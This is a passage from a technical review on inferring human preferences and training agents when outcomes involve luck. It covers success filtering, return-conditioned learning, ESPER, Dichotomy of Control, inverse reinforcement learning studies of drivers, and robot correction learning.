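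They then simulated judges and agents in a seven-by-seven grid with cliffs, where agents moved at random some of the time. When the agent moved at random half the time, judges who knew this produced an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for judges who expected perfection. But when the agent moved at random 10% of the time, judges who expected perfection produced a higher average return, 3.11 compared with 1.47 for judges with accurate beliefs. Accurate beliefs gave the best result in three of the four cases.

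In one experiment, people compared driving videos in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. After exclusions, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), although the effect was small. Neither group differed clearly from the people who had watched no video beforehand.

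Dandekar and colleagues conclude that beliefs about the car changed people's preferences. Their conclusion is supported by the more critical comments that people who had seen the crash wrote about the car's abilities. But watching a crash may also make people care more about avoiding one, just as the warning "BE CAREFUL!" may have done in the experiment with the cartoon elf. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence, so the effect on ordinary labels could differ.

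They advise showing judges how the agent currently behaves before asking for comparisons. The examples have to be representative, because leaving out the agent's failures would push judges towards riskier choices.

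## Does copying only successful attempts copy luck?

A programmer can train a robot or a language model without judges by recording many attempts and having it copy the ones that went well. The results replace the judges' labels, so a bad decision that turned out well still counts as a success.

These methods learn what to do, not what people want. They are relevant to preferences only when someone treats success as evidence of intent or quality, for example by taking a person's successful runs as a record of what they were trying to achieve.

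### Asking for a high return

Success filtering discards the failed runs and trains a model to imitate the actions in the rest. Return-conditioned learning keeps every run but labels it with its return. The model learns which actions usually came before each return, and the user then asks for a high one. Decision Transformer, from 2021, is a well-known example. Both approaches rely on the same probability:

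P(action | result) ∝ P(action) × P(result | action)

where P(action) is how often the action appears in the records.

Suppose half of Ruth's recorded lunches were in the canteen and half were trips to the noodle shop. A return of 5 appears only on the days she found a table at the noodle shop. A model asked for a return of 5 will therefore choose the noodle shop every day and get 0.5 on average, half the canteen's return.

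Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, use a gambling task with three actions, each taken in a third of the records. One always pays 1. Another is a gamble that pays 1 half the time and loses 6 otherwise, an average of −2.5. The last is a worse gamble that averages −5. If the user asks for a return of 1, the sure action supplies two thirds of the matching runs and the first gamble supplies one third. The model copies those proportions, so it obtains

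2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

More data doesn't help, because the model has learned the proportions correctly. The error comes from the matching runs, which leave out every loss, so the gamble always wins in them. Maximum entropy IRL makes a similar mistake when it treats luck as something the person controls. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), return-conditioned learning is sure to find the best policy only if the world is nearly deterministic, the records cover expert behaviour, and each return points to a single best action.

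Filtering does less harm when success is all that matters. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, test a choice between two actions that each give a reward of 1 or 0. In one version, the better action succeeds 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the records, while the worse one succeeds 10% of the time and makes up the other 90%. The two are then equally common among the successes, so a model that copies the successes will succeed 50% of the time. This is better than the 18% in the records but far below the 90% it would get by always choosing the better action. By the same formula, collecting new runs with this model and filtering again would raise its success rate to 82%, and a third round would raise it to 89%. Repetition doesn't help, though, when only a gamble can reach the target. However many rounds Ruth's imitator went through, only the noodle shop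 could produce a return of 5.

### Grouping runs by what the agent did

Paster and colleagues' repair, called ESPER, replaces each run's return with the average return of similar runs. It has three steps.

One network sorts the runs into groups. A second predicts each action from the state and the group, and a third predicts the next state from the earlier states, the actions and the group. Training rewards the sorting network when the group helps to predict actions, and penalises it when the group helps to predict chance outcomes. If one group held Ruth's lucky trips and another held the trips when she went hungry, the group would reveal whether a table was free. The penalty would therefore push the network to merge those two groups, but it would not discourage sorting trips by destination.

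Next, the method calculates each group's average return, which is 1 for the canteen and 0.5 for the noodle shop. Finally, it trains a return-conditioned model on these averages. The highest return a user can now ask for is 1, and the model gets it by going to the canteen.

Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a model reliably achieves a target only if knowing the target would not improve predictions of the next state. Their first proof covered models that see only the present state, but Yang and colleagues found a counterexample. Suppose an agent makes two choices, each 0 or 1, and the target is for them to match. A model with no memory picks each number half the time at both steps, so its choices match only half the time. The corrected theorem requires a model that remembers the whole run.

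The tests used the gambling task and two games, Connect Four and a short version of the sliding puzzle 2048. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it sometimes fails to block the rightmost column. The agent can always win by playing well, or it can try to win quickly by stacking pieces on the right, which usually fails. In 2048, new tiles appear at random. The table gives the best average score each method achieved, where 1 is the maximum. Conservative Q-learning estimates the expected return of each action, so it averages over lucky and unlucky outcomes.

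| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 or 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper gives two Connect Four scores for Decision Transformer, 0.80 in a table and 0.20 in the text. The lower score is more likely to be right, because a version with a simpler network scored 0.24. In 2048, using all 5 million recorded steps instead of 5% of them brought ESPER closer to its targets but did not help Decision Transformer.

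ESPER needs a reasonably good model of how the world responds to actions, because the penalty for revealing luck doesn't work without one. Its performance can also vary between training runs, because training networks against each other is sensitive to settings and the same records can be grouped in many different ways.

### Conditioning only on what actions control

Yang and colleagues object that ESPER ignores randomness in the rewards themselves and can blend two very different behaviours with the same average return. Their method, Dichotomy of Control, replaces the return given to the model with a code that describes how the run will continue.

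One network compresses the rest of a run into the code, and the policy learns to imitate the recorded actions given the code. At every step, the code must have zero mutual information with the reward and the next state given the history and the present action, so someone who already knew the history and action could not predict either any better by knowing the code. For Ruth, the code may contain "goes to the noodle shop" but not "finds a table".

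The codes have no obvious order from bad to good, so the method needs two more networks, one to predict the average return for each code and one to learn which codes are plausible from the starting state. To act, the computer samples many plausible codes, picks the one with the highest predicted return and follows its policy. Yang and colleagues prove that the policy's true average return equals the prediction if the constraint holds exactly, training is perfect and the records reflect the true odds.

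On the two-action task, Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible score at every setting, while return-conditioning and filtering chose between the actions at random. In FrozenLake, a grid where the agent may slip sideways, all the methods did about equally well when 30% of the recorded actions were random. Dichotomy of Control did better than the others at 50%, and at 70% Decision Transformer was hardly better than copying every run. Dichotomy of Control also generally beat Decision Transformer in simulated robots with added noise. Its drawbacks are that it needs extra networks and sampling and, more importantly, that it can't reliably join the good parts of different runs into a better one.

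### Imitating successes at other goals

Copying successes can make a policy worse even when nobody sets a reckless target. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that pursue several goals. After each run, the method labels the actions with whatever outcome they led to and treats them as examples of how to reach that outcome.

They show that copying only successful attempts amounts to two steps. The first averages the agent's behaviour across all its goals, and the second gives more weight to actions that are likely to reach the current goal. The second step always helps, but the first can do so much harm that the agent ends up performing worse than before.

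For example, suppose an agent pursues goals X and Y equally often and knows the best action for each. Its action for Y reaches Y 40% of the time, and its action for X reaches Y 30% of the time. Of the runs that reach Y, four in seven used the action for Y and three in seven used the action for X. An agent that copies these runs will reach Y 36% of the time instead of 40%. Eysenbach and colleagues give an example in which one round of imitation lowers the reward by 13%, and they prove that further rounds can keep making performance worse.

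With a single goal there is nothing to average, and repeated rounds lead to the best policy if each update is exact. For several goals, they propose learning the average behaviour separately and dividing it out. On a standard set of goal-reaching tasks, the median gain from this was only 3%. The gain was 149% when they made some actions much more common than others, and 62% when they did the same with goals. They suggest that the standard tasks may be easy by accident.

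### When apparent randomness is knowledge

The reverse mistake is to treat an informed choice as noise. Suppose the noodle shop puts up a sign when it has a table, and Ruth can see the sign from her desk but the observer can't. She goes only when a table is free, which is one day in ten, and always eats. Her average return is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. An observer who knows her values and the 10% odds would fit a beta of about 4.4 and attribute her trips to carelessness, although she never makes a mistake.

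A robot that copied her without seeing the sign would go on random days and average 0.95. Neither correction for luck would help, because the records no longer reflect the odds the robot will face. Every noodle trip in the records succeeds, so ESPER would give those trips an average return of 5 and recommend them every day.

Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, give the example of drivers who slow down because they have heard a forecast of ice. A self-driving car trained on their behaviour, but without access to the forecast, could treat its own high speed as evidence that the road is clear. High speed was evidence of a clear road in the training data, because the drivers knew the forecast when they chose their speed.

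They demonstrate this with a choice of five levers. One lever pays 75% of the time, and the others pay 25%. The expert knows which lever is best and pulls it 60% of the time. Suppose the imitator pulls a lever at random and gets nothing. The chance that it picked the best one is now 8%. An imitator that treats its own choice as an expert's puts the chance at 33%, up from 20% before the pull. It therefore tends to repeat whatever it did first.

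A further experiment separately varied how randomly the expert acted and how reliably the special lever paid out. The expert ranged from always pulling the special lever to pulling levers at random, and the lever's chance of paying out ranged from 100% to 50%. An imitator that learned only from payouts did about as well as the expert throughout. The ordinary imitator did so only when the expert's choices were noisier than the lever's payouts. With a consistent expert and an unreliable lever, it relied mostly on its own past actions and failed.

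The proposed remedy is to let the learner explore and train a network to infer the hidden fact from what happens. In three simulated control tasks this clearly beat ordinary copying, and in two of them it matched a method that could ask the expert for advice. But it requires access to the environment and more training. In theory, recorded demonstrations alone are enough, but only under strong assumptions, such as that they include every action in every state infinitely often.

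### How language agents filter their attempts

Success filtering is now a standard way to train language models to act as agents, according to *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026). In *Marathoner* (2026), for example, a strong model attempted 53,000 tasks using three agent programs, and the researchers trained on the 40,820 runs that passed every test. Filtering works better than training on every run. In *daVinci-Agency* (2026), a model that averaged 0.405 across several benchmarks scored 0.205 after training on unfiltered runs and 0.421 after training on successful ones.

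Many of these successes are not reliably repeatable. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports an agent that solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, but only 15.5% on all five of five attempts. *AgentLens* (2026) classifies between 0.5% and 23.2% of successful coding runs as "Lucky Passes", depending on the model. In most of these, the agent either found a fix by chance after incoherent attempts or wrote a partial fix that passed because the tests were weak.

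This differs from the luck in Ruth's lunches. If the same edits to the same program would pass again, the variation came from the agent's own choices, not from randomness in the world. Copying a fix that the agent found by accident may be useful, but copying one that passed only because the tests were weak teaches the model to do poor work.

Some teams check for luck. *InfoFlow* (2025) ran each of 18,000 search tasks twice, then used a second model to remove runs that reached the right answer by chance or through flawed reasoning, which left about 3,450. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes sampling four answers to each question and favouring questions where the surviving answers agree. Agreement is good evidence against a lucky guess, but a model can make the same mistake four times. *EvoCUA* (2026) instead uses repeated attempts to decide how many runs to collect for each task.

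Sakib (2026) offers the most direct correction in *Luck Is Not Skill*. In a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task, he gives every attempt in a group the same schedule of tool failures and grading errors. He defines the luck share as the fraction of the variance in reward that the schedule explains. If the luck share is 0.5, sharing the schedule halves the variance of the difference between two attempts.

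Without a shared schedule, differences between attempts can be due entirely to chance. If the grader wrongly fails 10% of correct answers, there is a 57% chance that eight correct attempts won't all get the same grade. Sakib trained a small model on simulated office tasks with three random seeds. When tools failed at random, sharing the schedule raised the final success rate by an average of 5.1 percentage points. But it missed his preregistered target for faster learning, and it made no clear difference when the grader was unreliable. The method works only where the trainer controls the randomness, as in a simulator.

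### How robots learn from their attempts

A real robot can't replay the same slip or bounce. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) instead train a network on both successes and failures to predict how many steps remain until the task is done. They use its predictions to estimate how much better or worse each action is than the robot's usual behaviour, and label the action positive or negative. The robot then acts as if asked for positive actions. On some of the hardest tasks, including folding laundry and making espresso, the full method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

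This removes only some of the luck. The estimate adds the rewards over a stretch of the run to the change in predicted value from the start of the stretch to its end. The prediction averages over any later luck, but when the estimate uses one recorded run, it includes all the luck within the stretch. The same happens in the identity where advantage and luck add up to r + V(s′) − V(s). The method also labels every human correction positive, which assumes that people always correct the robot well.

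It is unclear how much the advantage labels help in general. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), neither success filtering nor any of three versions of advantage labelling improved a chess-playing robot by more than the noise in the evaluation. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), success filtering helped at first, and then the gains levelled off.

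Failures may be worth keeping for other reasons. In *EndoRSI* (2026), an endoscopy robot that learned only from its own successes levelled off at 3 successful insertions out of 21, while one that also learned from failures reached 17. The second robot's instructions and settings also changed along the way, so learning from failures may not explain the whole difference.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) offers a different check, judging a demonstration by how it affects the trained robot's average return over new runs rather than by how the demonstration itself turned out. A lucky demonstration that taught a bad habit would then get a low score, provided there were enough new runs to average out the luck.

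### Inferring wants from successes

Filtering becomes a problem for preference inference when an observer removes failed runs as bad demonstrations. Suppose Ruth has a beta of 1, knows the true odds and values noodles at 5. She eats in the canteen on 62% of days, finds a table at the noodle shop on about 4%, and goes hungry on the other 34%. The observer assumes that nobody wants to miss lunch and discards the hungry days.

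In the runs he keeps, every trip to the noodle shop ends in noodles, yet Ruth goes there only about 6% of the time. If he estimates the odds from these runs too, he will think she is certain to get a table. He then has to conclude that noodles are worth −1.8 to her, less than going hungry. If he uses the true odds of 10%, his estimate falls to −18. To recover the true value of 5, he has to use the true odds and include the days she went hungry.

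## What do studies with robots and drivers show?

Researchers who study drivers, or people working with robots, rarely know what those people value. They usually test a model by how well it predicts what someone does next, but accurate predictions don't guarantee that the inferred rewards are right. For example, if Ruth overestimates her chance of getting a table, an observer who assumes Ruth knows the true odds can still predict her trips almost perfectly by overestimating how much she likes noodles.

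Testing whether a method recovers people's values requires knowing their true values. Some robot studies set these values by telling people what to aim for. The driving studies mostly measure how well a method predicts behaviour.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) tested their method on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers. Over 12 weeks, the drivers covered more than 100,000 miles in over 3,000 hours. The researchers matched the data to a road map, split it into about 13,000 trips, and dropped roughly 30% of these as too short, circular or noisy. They used a fifth of the rest to infer the drivers' rewards and kept 7,403 trips for testing.

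Their map had more than 300,000 road segments (the states) and 900,000 possible moves between them (the actions). The reward was a weighted sum of 22 features, such as the miles driven on each type of road and the number of left turns. One set of weights described all the drivers. The computer then predicted the route of each test trip from its start and destination.

| Method | Route distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
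|---|---|---|
| Fastest route, judged by the speed of each road | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning, which looks for rewards that make the recorded routes clearly the best | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann choice at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum entropy IRL was significantly better than the others on both measures, although it beat the Boltzmann model by only 1.5 percentage points of distance. It also gave the drivers' actual routes a typical probability nearly three times as high as the Boltzmann model did.

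This method recommends the risky shortcut in RiskyPath, so its success needs explaining. To handle uncertain results, the 2008 paper assumes that chance has only a limited effect on behaviour, and it models Pittsburgh's roads as if every turn had a certain result. Both assumptions are reasonable for routes, because chance mostly affects how long it takes to drive along a street. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues explain in a follow-up, *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, that they included each road's expected travel time in its cost instead of modelling the actual time. This averages out the luck, so it isn't counted as the driver's choice.

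Suppose a motorway takes 10 minutes on nine days out of ten and 40 minutes on the tenth, an average of 13, while a back road always takes 12. If each minute lowers a driver's utility by 1, the formula with average times predicts that she takes the motorway on 27% of trips. If it treated quick and slow motorway drives as separate runs, it would predict 87%, as if she could choose a day without a jam.

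Averages can still leave out a driver's reason for caution. A driver might avoid the motorway because a 40-minute delay there would make her passenger miss a flight. The features included the type of road but not how much its travel time varied, so the method would record her choice as a dislike of motorways.

Some of the remaining variation came from what the drivers knew. In the first study, a driver who left her usual route to avoid an accident would have looked inconsistent. When Ziebart and colleagues added the time of day, accidents, roadworks and congestion, the method correctly predicted 82.6% of the distance, and at least 90% of the route on 61.0% of trips. The fastest-route rule scored almost the same in both papers, so the test trips were probably comparable.

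The inferred rewards included a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for each road segment, which discouraged routes made up of many short roads. The study doesn't compare this or any other inferred penalty with independent evidence of what drivers cared about.

### Stopping at a yellow light

Chance matters more when a driver has to decide whether to risk a ticket. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, asked 30 people online to imagine approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. If they accelerated and the light turned red, they would get a $500 ticket. If they stopped, they would return the car late and pay a different fine.

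The light turned red either 95% or 5% of the time. Some questions gave the chance directly, while others gave a frequency, such as red for 19 of the last 380 cars that accelerated. A third kind gave the chance only as "some probability". People answered once with an eight-second limit and once without. In every version, most of them chose to stop. The researchers calculated that stopping was the better choice when the chance was 95%, but the worse one when it was 5%.

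The Boltzmann model can't explain a majority for the worse option. Kwon and colleagues compared it with cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics that distorts both the rewards and the odds before applying the Boltzmann formula. The distorted value of a reward R is

v(R) = R^a if R is zero or more

v(R) = −λ × (−R)^b if R is negative

The exponents a and b lie between 0 and 1. Lower values make differences between large amounts feel smaller. When λ is above 1, losses count for more than gains of the same size. The distorted weight of a probability p is

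w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The formula for losses is the same, with a separate exponent in place of γ. With γ at 0.61, a 5% chance gets a weight of 13% and a 90% chance gets 71%. If a gamble has several possible gains, the best one gets the weight w(p₁), the next gets w(p₁ + p₂) − w(p₁), and so on. Losses are weighted the same way, starting from the worst. Kwon and colleagues rescale the weights to add up to one, multiply each by the distorted value of its outcome, and use the total in place of the expected reward.

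Both models fitted people's answers about equally well when the light usually turned red. When it rarely did, prospect theory fitted much better (p < 0.001). In the fitted model, people stopped because they overestimated both the chance of a red light and how bad it would be to run it.

But people may dislike running red lights. The calculation counts only the fines, so anyone who also cared about safety or the law would look irrational for stopping. In a separate check where one option paid much more, people chose it 93% of the time. This shows they took the fines into account, but it doesn't rule out a moderate dislike of running a red light, which would matter only when the options paid similar amounts.

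### Building a tower with a robot

Kwon and colleagues' second experiment used points instead of fines. A person and a robot arm stacked five cups into a tower. A stable tower always earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 if it stood, but it collapsed four times in five, so it was worth 21 on average. Fifty people watched videos of both towers and said which they would build. Most chose the stable one, and prospect theory again fitted the choices better than the Boltzmann model.

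The statistical tests overstate this result. The researchers fitted both models to the same choices they used to score them, and prospect theory has more adjustable parameters. The sample size in the test also matches the 30 random sets of parameters drawn by the fitting program, not the 50 people. The very small p-value therefore shows that the fit was stable, but not that it would hold for other people.

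Prospect theory predicts a preference for the stable tower only with some values of its parameters. The table shows four combinations of parameter values. Economists often use the ones in the second row.

| a | γ | Weight of the 20% chance | Value of stable tower | Value of unstable tower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 20 | 21 |
| 0.88 | 0.61 | 26% | 14.0 | 15.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 26% | 8.1 | 6.8 |
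| 1 | 0.35 | 18% | 20 | 19.0 |

In the last two rows, the person favours the stable tower, but for different reasons. In the third row, they get less out of each extra point as the total grows. In the fourth, they value every point equally but treat the chance of success as lower than it is. One choice between two towers can't show which explanation is right.

In a harder test, reported in an appendix, 17 people played two maze games in which the rewards had a 5% chance of being very different from usual. The researchers fitted the models to each person's moves in one game and used them to predict that person's moves in the other, and prospect theory predicted them better (p < 0.05). Twelve of the 17 chose a 5% chance of 25 points over a certain 2, and 15 gave up some average reward to avoid a 5% chance of losing 10. Giving small chances too much weight would explain both choices.

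Kwon and colleagues also had ten people build towers with a real robot arm. After ten practice rounds, each person built one tower with a robot that used the Boltzmann model and one with a robot that used prospect theory. People built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The Boltzmann robot predicted the unstable tower and often reached for the cup the person wanted. People finished sooner with the prospect-theory robot, and its arm travelled a shorter distance (p < 0.05 for both).

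A robot that only needs to keep out of a person's way can do so by predicting that they will choose the stable tower, whatever their reason. The reason would matter if the robot had to choose a tower on the person's behalf, because someone who misjudged the odds might want it to build the other one. The experiment also didn't test whether the robot could infer what people valued, because the robot was given the points and the odds.

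### Following an erratic car

Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, tried to infer people's priorities and their attitude to risk together. They extended a method that Majumdar, Singh and colleagues had introduced earlier that year. It assumes that a person considers a range of possible odds and plans for the worst of them:

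perceived cost = the highest, over all odds q in the person's range, of the average cost under q

If the range contains only the true odds, the person is risk-neutral and minimises the average cost. If it contains every possible set of odds, they consider only the worst possible outcome.

Suppose a driver who stays close to the car in front loses 10 points if that car brakes and none if it doesn't, while a driver who hangs back always loses 4. If the car brakes 30% of the time, staying close loses 3 points on average and is the better choice. A driver who thinks the chance of braking could be anywhere from 50% to 85% plans for the worst case, an average loss of 8.5 points, and hangs back.

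Ten people used a steering wheel and pedals to follow a simulated car as closely as they could without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car randomly did nothing, accelerated or slowed down (a 30% chance each), or changed lanes (a 10% chance). The researchers described these manoeuvres to the drivers but not the odds. Each person practised for a minute, then drove for one minute to train the models and another to test them.

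The risk-sensitive model's error in predicting the distance between the cars was between 2.6% and 22% lower than the risk-neutral model's, and about 11% lower on average. It helped most with cautious drivers. Driver 2 stayed about six car lengths back, and the method inferred that this person put the chance of braking at between 50% and 85%. When the cars got close, the model correctly gave a probability of about 89% that this driver would slow down. Its predictions were worst when the cars were far apart and little was at stake. Both models did equally well with Driver 4, who followed at about three car lengths.

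The choice of model also changed what people seemed to care about. The table shows two drivers' inferred weights for four of the six features.

| Priority | Driver 2, risk-neutral | Driver 2, risk-sensitive | Driver 5, risk-neutral | Driver 5, risk-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not getting too close | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Not falling behind | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Matching the leader's speed | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
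| Accelerating smoothly | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Under the risk-neutral model, driver 5 cares almost as much about keeping a safe gap as about keeping up, whereas under the risk-sensitive model, keeping up matters about nine times as much as the gap. The risk-sensitive model predicted this driver's position about 13% better, but the study did not measure the driver's priorities independently, so it can't show which estimate of them is right.

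The inferred range of odds is also hard to interpret. In the example above, a driver who knows that the chance is 30%, but counts the danger as a loss of 28 instead of 10, also expects to lose about 8.5 by staying close. The method classifies the first driver as sensitive to risk, but someone who had seen only a minute or two of driving could believe that the leading car usually brakes. Asking the drivers afterwards to estimate the odds would have helped to separate their beliefs about the odds from their attitudes to risk.

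### Why caution on the road is hard to read

The leading car in this game chose its manoeuvres regardless of what the follower did, so it was a source of pure chance. Real drivers react to each other. A motorist who wants to merge has to predict whether the next driver will make room, which may depend on how the motorist starts to merge.

Suppose merging now is worth 3 to a driver if the other driver makes room and −12 if she doesn't, while waiting is worth 0. Merging is the better choice only if the chance that she makes room is above 80%. An observer who knows that drivers make room 60% of the time sees him merge and concludes that a failed merge is no worse than −4.5 for him. But he may have seen her slow down and wave him in, in which case the observer has wrongly inferred that he tolerates danger, when he merged because he knew she would make room.

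*SocialTraj* (2025) predicts how the cars around a self-driving car will move. It treats each driver as an optimal planner with an unknown reward function, and uses the maximum entropy formula to infer how the driver trades off safety, efficiency and comfort. From this it infers how much weight the driver gives to other people's interests, and it updates the estimate as the driver's car moves. The method treats behaviour as evidence of a driver's aims instead of as chance, so a driver who fails to make room because she is looking at her phone could seem selfish.

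*Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (2026) applies game theory to cut-ins, where one driver moves into the gap in front of another. In a game, each driver's best action depends on what they expect the other to do. An observer using such a model therefore needs the right assumptions about both the drivers' expectations and their rewards.

A simpler option is to make other cars part of the state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) uses data from 47 people who played a driving game on a three-lane road. Players scored points faster at higher speeds and had to overtake every other car before running out of fuel or crashing. The state consists of the player's speed and lane and, for each lane, the speed of the car ahead, the gap to it and the gap to the car behind. The method covers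 drivers who plan between 2.4 and 4.8 seconds ahead, whereas the most far-sighted driver that Chan and colleagues simulated planned 0.7 seconds ahead.

Those numbers are exact, but a player has to judge them by eye. Someone who underestimates the gap behind them will change lanes less often, and an observer who assumes they judge it correctly may infer that they dislike changing lanes. On a real road, a car's sensors may also detect things behind a parked van that the driver can't see. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) includes attention in its model of how people plan, which could help separate what someone wants from what they failed to notice.

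Crashes are rare, which makes the problem worse. If a manoeuvre led to a crash once in a million times, an observer would need about three million recordings to have a 95% chance of seeing a crash. He therefore can't estimate the odds of a crash from a few thousand trips, and he learns even less about the odds the driver had in mind. Like Ruth's detour along the canal, a long gap shows only that the chance the driver assigns to a crash, multiplied by how bad he thinks it would be, is high enough to justify the delay.

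Near misses are more common, but they depend on a mix of skill, luck and other people's reactions. An experimenter could learn more by changing one cause at a time. If drivers leave a shorter gap when they can see past a lorry, poor visibility explains part of their caution. If telling them the true accident rate changes the gap they leave, a false belief about that rate explains part of their behaviour.

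### When a correction fits no reward the robot knows

People who teach robots can also want something that the robot can't represent. Suppose a robot carries a cup too high above a table and its owner pushes the arm down. If the robot's reward function doesn't include the cup's height, the robot may attribute the push to something the function does include, such as the distance to a laptop, and learn the wrong preference.

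In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) use a low beta as a warning that the person may care about something missing from the robot's list of features. The robot estimates beta together with the weights of those features. Weights that explain what the person did get a high beta, but if the behaviour looks careless under every set of weights, beta is low for all of them. The researchers keep the overall size of the weights fixed, because otherwise a low beta could just mean large weights.

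The researchers first tested this on demonstrations in which twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model included three features: efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. The researchers varied what people tried to do.

- When people kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high beta to the correct weights.
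- When people kept it away from their own bodies, which the robot couldn't represent, beta was low for every set of weights.
- When they did the same from a different starting position, some of their paths also avoided the laptop. The robot became confident that the laptop was what mattered.
- When they kept the cup close to the table, they lowered it gradually, but the robot's formula favoured lowering it at once. A single demonstration looked careless, although all 12 together pointed to the right feature.

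We therefore can't conclude from a low beta that a feature is missing, or from a high beta that the robot has correctly inferred what the person wants. People with a false belief can also look careless to the robot, like the most extreme optimists that Ghosal and colleagues simulated.

For physical corrections, the robot has to work faster. Bobu and colleagues estimate beta from how much effort the person wasted:

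beta = k / (2c × (effort of the push − least effort that would have had the same effect))

Effort is the squared size of the push, k is the number of joint forces that make it up, and c sets how much the person dislikes effort. The effect is the change in the features that the robot knows. If someone pushes the arm straight down, and height is one of those features, little effort is wasted and beta is high. If they push mostly sideways, a much smaller push would have changed the height as much, so the robot infers that height probably wasn't the reason. It then changes its weights in proportion to the probability it assigns to one of its features explaining the push.

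In the main study, 12 people corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. The researchers showed each person the movement to teach, so they could measure how far the robot's final behaviour was from it. When the robot's model included the relevant feature, estimating beta made no significant difference compared with keeping it fixed (p = 0.9991). When the model lacked that feature, estimating beta brought the behaviour closer to the intended movement (p = 0.001), and people noticed fewer unwanted changes (p = 0.0046).

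This is better evidence than a prediction score of whether a method recovers people's values, although the participants were teaching the robot an aim they had been assigned. The robot avoided learning a false lesson, but it didn't learn the missing feature, and participants didn't feel that it understood them better.

### Telling people what the robot is unsure about

A robot may know about a feature and still get too little information to tell whether a person cares about it. Someone concentrating on keeping a cup upright may pass close to a laptop on some attempts and far from it on others. They may not care about the laptop, or they may care but have been too busy with the cup to show it.

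Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own beta, which represents how much attention the person paid to it:

P(run) ∝ exp(sum of beta × weight × feature, over all the features)

If the beta for the laptop is zero, its weight has no effect on the probability of any run, so we can't learn from the demonstrations how much the person cares about the laptop. The probabilities are the same if the weight is zero instead, so no number of similar demonstrations can distinguish the two cases.

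Their robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. It compares this variation with that in simulated demonstrations where the feature did or didn't influence the movement. A language model, GPT-5.2, first removes features that wouldn't matter to most people, such as the distance to a fork. The robot then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations that take it into account. When it infers the rewards, it gives that feature a low beta in the old demonstrations and a high one in the new ones. In simulations with 10 initial demonstrations and up to five more, this generally worked better than asking about random features.

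Merker and colleagues then had 12 people teach a real robot arm to carry a mug. The researchers told everyone that the mug should stay upright, close to the table and away from electronics and people. Each person gave new demonstrations under three conditions, in which the robot gave no guidance, showed the movement it had learned so far, or named the feature it was unsure about. The researchers chose the feature, so the robot always named the right one.

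The table shows how much the new demonstrations changed the true reward of the runs the robot judged best. A change of 1 equals the full range of rewards among the test runs.

| What the robot did before asking | How it weighted the new demonstrations | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | All features equally | −0.018 |
| Showed its movement | All features equally | −0.016 |
| Named the feature | All features equally | −0.017 |
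| Named the feature | More weight on the named feature | +0.021 |

Naming the feature helped only when the robot also assumed that people had paid attention to it. When the researchers applied the same assumption to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. Most of the gain therefore came from the changed assumption about attention, not from better demonstrations. The explanation still mattered because it justified that assumption. Most people reported focusing on the feature when the robot named it, but when the robot only showed its movement, people often misidentified what it had got wrong.

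The gain was small, at about 2% of the range, and naming the feature didn't make the task feel easier. Five people preferred having the feature named, five preferred seeing the robot's movement, and two preferred no guidance. Everyone also had instructions to care about all four aims. In ordinary use, a person asked about the laptop might make a show of avoiding it even if they didn't mind, and the robot would then infer a preference they didn't have. The researchers suggest that a robot could first ask whether the feature matters.

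### Moving the laptop instead of the robot

Physical corrections to a robot are ambiguous because one push changes several things. Dragging the robot's arm away from a laptop also lengthens the arm's path, changes its posture and moves it away from anything next to the laptop. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, propose letting people change the scene instead. The robot repeats the same movement in a virtual room while the person moves objects until the movement is acceptable. Because the movement stays the same, only the objects' positions can explain why it became acceptable.

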